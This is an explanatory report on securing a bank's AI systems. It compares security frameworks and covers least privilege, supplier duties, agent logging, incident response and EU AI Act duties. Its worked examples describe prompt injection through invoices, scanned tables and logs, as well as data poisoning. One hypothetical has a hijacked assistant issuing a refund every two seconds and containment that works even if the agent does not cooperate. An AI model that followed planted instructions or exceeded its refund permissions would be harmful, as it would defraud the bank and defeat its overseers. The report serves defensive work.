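| Control | Match in ISO/IEC 27002 | OWASP's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model access control | Five controls, including access rights and separation of duties | Fully covered |
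| Logging and monitoring | Controls 8.15 and 8.16 | Covered, but without the patterns specific to AI attacks |
| Rate limiting | None | Not covered |
| Anomalous input detection | None | Not yet covered in any ISO/IEC standard |

A full match means the bank can reuse its existing rules for accounts and permissions, provided someone applies them to the model. For monitoring, the bank can reuse its log collection software but has to configure it to detect patterns such as a customer uploading 60 versions of one invoice.

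The bank may also already limit requests, a control that the catalogue lacks. Most web teams do this to keep their servers from overloading. But a limit of 600 requests a minute, which might suit a website, would let an attacker send 10,000 queries in about 17 minutes.

The last row may now be out of date. In October 2026, after OWASP made its comparison, ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems. A summary by the consultancy IsecT, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), lists evasion among at least a dozen threats that the standard covers. The standard spends about a page on each threat's consequences, detection and mitigation. Advice on unusual inputs would fit there, but the summary doesn't mention anomaly detection or rate limits by name.

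The standard's one page per threat isn't enough for the bank to choose a detector or set its threshold. IsecT also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate outside attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. The bank still needs its ordinary risk assessment to cover a broken scanner or a dishonest employee.

### What the other frameworks add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including its effects on people. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. OWASP finds that the standard fully covers monitoring of AI systems, but only in general terms. A certificate can therefore show that the bank has a process for monitoring its assistant, but not that the monitoring would catch an attack.

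*SAFE-AI* (2025), a framework from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, starts from attacks. It links the techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue that US federal agencies must use. The framework considers the surrounding environment, the AI platform, the model and the data separately. If the bank already uses SP 800-53, its staff can look up data poisoning and see which of their controls need to change.

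The Cyber AI Profile gives each outcome in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for AI. An outcome is a result an organisation wants, such as "incidents are contained". The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and attacks carried out with AI.

Existing security practices apply to much of the profile. Megas and colleagues list 21 outcomes for securing AI systems under "Identify", the part of the framework that covers inventories, risk assessment and improvement. For 10 of them, the main advice is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The other 11 include keeping data inventories, which is a top priority because altered training data may be a sign of poisoning.

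NIST's other project adapts individual SP 800-53 controls through overlays, which are sets of changes and explanations that fit a general catalogue to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with 11 example controls. Five of the 11 already belong to the standard set for systems of moderate importance. NIST kept the wording of every requirement and added an explanation of how each control applies to AI. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggested when to scan.

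This approach saves effort for an organisation that already uses the standard controls. It is less useful to a start-up without a security programme, because the overlay leaves out basic controls that organisations are expected to have already.

Neither NIST project is finished. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft of the profile in 2026, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the comments as under review. NIST had planned the first overlay drafts for the spring quarter of 2026, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only a concept paper and the annotated outline.

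The names changed that month because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlay project, formerly COSAiS, is now COSIS. Older documents keep their original wording, so anyone looking for this guidance needs to search under both names.

ETSI, a European standards body, offers a shorter list of requirements in EN 304 223 (2025). The standard has 13 principles covering a system from design to retirement, and it assigns duties to developers, system operators and the people responsible for data. A bank could use it as a list of questions for a supplier.

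The best starting point depends on which security framework the organisation already uses. A bank certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the management standard that accompanies the 27002 catalogue, can add ISO/IEC 27090 to its risk assessment without reorganising anything. A bank that uses SP 800-53 would find *SAFE-AI* easier to start with. Following every framework at once would mostly produce several descriptions of the same controls.

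### Least privilege, worked through

The first example in NIST's outline is control AC-06, least privilege. It is already in the moderate set, and NIST applies it continuously, from training to maintenance. An organisation may be able to enforce it through the identity system it already uses.

For AI, NIST asks the organisation to identify the minimum access that each user, service, model and pipeline needs. It suggests giving separate identities to training pipelines, monitoring agents and the services that run the model. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects these permissions to change during the system's life and links the control to attacks that poison a model or its data.

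The outline's own examples are software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants. The table applies the same control to the bank's fraud classifier.

| Identity | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Read the approved training set; save a candidate model | Read other customer records; release a model |
| Scoring service | Use the released model to score payments | Change the model; read the training set |
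| Monitoring software | Read scores and access logs | Change scores, models or logs |
| Data scientist | Start training; test candidate models | Release a model |
| Release manager | Release a candidate that has passed its tests | Change the candidate or its test results |

If the first three programs shared one account, an intruder who broke into the scoring service could poison the training set and delete the record of it. With separate accounts, the intruder could still copy the classifier or interfere with the scores the service sends out, but couldn't alter the next version of the classifier.

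The permissions should also last only as long as the work requires. If the bank retrains the classifier once a month, the pipeline needs access to the training set for perhaps six hours each time. The bank can issue a credential that expires when the run ends, so a thief who finds it a week later can't use it.

An auditor can check the control by comparing the actual permissions with the table and then trying the forbidden actions. For example, releasing a model from a data scientist's account should fail. The auditor should also look for accounts that belong to former employees or abandoned projects, because those tend to keep their access until someone removes it.

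AC-06 reduces the number of people and programs that can tamper with the data directly. It doesn't stop the fraud ring's undisputed payments, which enter the training set through an authorised route.

### Dividing duties with the model's supplier

If the bank rents its language model from another company, neither can run all the controls alone. The table shows one reasonable way to divide them between the provider, which develops and hosts the model, and the bank, which deploys it.

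| Duty | Provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Restricts and monitors access | Asks for evidence of this |
| Limiting use | Limits the bank's account | Limits each customer |
| Changing the model | Announces changes in advance | Repeats its tests before switching |
| Controlling actions | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | Sets permissions and refund limits |
| Keeping logs | Records requests to its servers | Records customers, retrieved passages and actions |
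| Handling incidents | Reports flaws and breaches to the bank | Disables tools; informs customers and regulators |

Limits on use are easy to overlook. The provider may see all of the bank's traffic as one account, so it can't tell that one customer has sent 5,000 of the day's 80,000 questions. If each company assumes that the other is watching for heavy use by one customer, it will go unmonitored. OWASP recommends that when only the deployer can practically run a control, the two companies explicitly assign it in writing. Monitoring may also work better on the deployer's side, as long as the provider explains what to monitor.

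The contract matters most during an incident. Megas and colleagues advise coordinating the response with outside AI suppliers, and note that a leak of personal data may trigger a legal duty to notify people. The bank should agree in advance on a contact, a deadline for reports and access to the provider's logs.

If the bank develops its own model, it has both sets of duties. Even if it only downloads an open-weight model, it takes on some of the provider's duties, because it has to protect its own copy and there may be nobody to warn it about newly discovered flaws.

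### Logs that can explain an agent's actions

An ordinary payment log would show that the assistant's account sent £240 to a card at 14:05, but not why. For each use of a tool, OWASP recommends recording the tool's name, the details of the request, the identity behind it and whether a person approved it. An identifier should link all the steps of one task, even when several agents take part. The log should also record every change to the agent's long-term memory and whether the policy allowed or refused each action.

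With these records, an analyst could trace the refund to an invoice the assistant had read 20 seconds earlier. The assistant's written reasoning may help too, but OWASP warns that it is also model output and doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its decision. An investigator should rely first on the model's inputs and outputs and the actions that followed.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. OWASP also suggests making tampering visible. Software can hash the input, the output, the model's version and its settings together, sign the result and get a timestamp from an independent service. Signing the output alone would prove little, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. The independent timestamp prevents someone with the signing key from backdating a record.

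OWASP expects regulation to require records to be kept for several years, so it advises planning for signatures that future quantum computers couldn't forge. But the EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for only six months at minimum. Longer storage also creates the privacy problems that come with any extra copy of customers' data, so the bank shouldn't choose the longest period by default.

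### Incidents that outrun the analysts

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant issue a £240 refund every two seconds. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to notice the alert, understand it and find someone with authority to act, the assistant will by then have issued 450 refunds totalling £108,000.

The bank can prevent most of this loss by having the payment software act before the analyst does. If the assistant normally issues about a dozen refunds an hour, the software could stop at 20 and wait for a person. The loss would then be at most £4,800, however long the analyst took. A busy day might also trigger the limit, but that would only delay some legitimate refunds.

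Megas and colleagues note that incidents started by AI can move faster than people, which makes containment more important, but that the methods of containment remain the same. The bank could indeed already cancel a credential or disconnect a program, but it now has to decide in advance when software may do so without human approval.

OWASP recommends defining what counts as an incident before deployment, then ranking each one by its harm, its spread and whether it is still going on. The restrictions should work even if the agent doesn't cooperate, so asking the assistant to stop isn't enough. For the false refunds, the response might go as follows:

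1. The payment software cancels the assistant's permission to issue refunds. The assistant can still answer questions if nothing suggests that its answers are unsafe.
2. Staff stop the routine deletion of logs and save the assistant's memory, its recent inputs and the documents it read.
3. Analysts find the invoice that caused the refunds and search for similar ones.
4. The development team removes the invoice from the index, along with anything the assistant remembered or wrote because of it.
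5. The team restores the last known good version, runs the attack against it many times and returns the refund permission only if the payment software blocks every attempt.
6. The risk owner updates the risk assessment, and the team adds the attack to its regular tests.

The fourth step has no close equivalent for most software. If the assistant had saved a note that "invoices from this supplier qualify for automatic refunds", deleting the invoice wouldn't delete the note, and the refunds could start again.

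Another AI system could do some of the analysts' work, such as comparing thousands of sessions to find related attacks. OWASP accepts this as a supplement to human oversight but warns that the defending agent is also a target. An attacker could plant instructions in the logs the agent reads. The bank should therefore allow this agent to restrict the assistant but never to give it more access.

### Flaws without patches

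When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, the supplier usually changes some code and releases a patch. The bank installs it, scans its computers to confirm that the old version is gone and closes the case. A flaw in a model may have no such fix. Megas and colleagues point out that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model, its training data or the infrastructure it depends on.

Suppose testers discover that the assistant follows instructions hidden in scanned tables. The provider might train a new version that resists most of them, but this would take time and might weaken the model in other ways. Meanwhile, the bank could block scanned tables, stop the assistant from issuing refunds after it reads one, or require an employee to approve those refunds. The bank should keep the case open, with a named owner and a review date, because the model still has the flaw.

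The bank also needs to adjust its process for approving changes. An administrator can often predict what a small change to ordinary software will do, but Megas and colleagues warn that the effect of a change to an AI system can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and recommends scanning for vulnerabilities after any significant change to the model or its pipeline. The bank should therefore test the system whenever it adopts a new model version or even rewords a prompt.

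The tests are less conclusive than usual because a language model may refuse a planted instruction today and follow it tomorrow. If an attack works in 2 per cent of runs, a single run will miss it 98 per cent of the time, and twenty runs will all miss it 67 per cent of the time. The bank would need 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

An auditor used to marking controls as "pass" or "fail" should instead ask for the number of attacks attempted, the number that succeeded and the exact version tested. Even if none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. These figures apply only to the attacks in the test.

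The auditor can still check the refund limit with a few requests because the payment software enforces it. Moving a limit from the model into ordinary software therefore makes it easier to audit and harder to bypass.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Security will become a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain that level throughout the system's life. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to do so.

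The article requires developers, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't require a particular technology or set a maximum rate of successful attacks.

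The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 15 will therefore apply to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to its fraud classifier, which is exempt for the same reason as under Article 10. An assistant that only answers questions and issues refunds would normally fall outside Article 15 too, although it may be easier to attack than the credit model. The Act assigns these duties based on the harm a system could do to people's safety or rights, so its categories are a poor guide to where a bank's security risk is greatest.

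A draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, may make "appropriate" more precise. It is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability. The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the Commission then recognises it as a harmonised standard, developers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. A one-year delay would push publication past the first deadline.

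### How many organisations do this?

The best-known figures come from IBM, which sells products and services to address the problem. For its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Of these, 13 per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of that group said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. Of all the organisations surveyed, 63 per cent had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

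IBM sells security and AI governance products, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. The 97 per cent also comes from only about 78 organisations, all of which had been breached through AI. Without a comparison group, the figure can't show how much access controls would have helped. If nearly every organisation lacked such controls in 2025, those that weren't breached would have lacked them too.

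The 63 per cent figure is more useful as a rough sign of how early most organisations were in this work, though it covers only those that had been breached. It also measures policies rather than working controls, and a bank could have an AI policy without knowing who can change its assistant's prompt.
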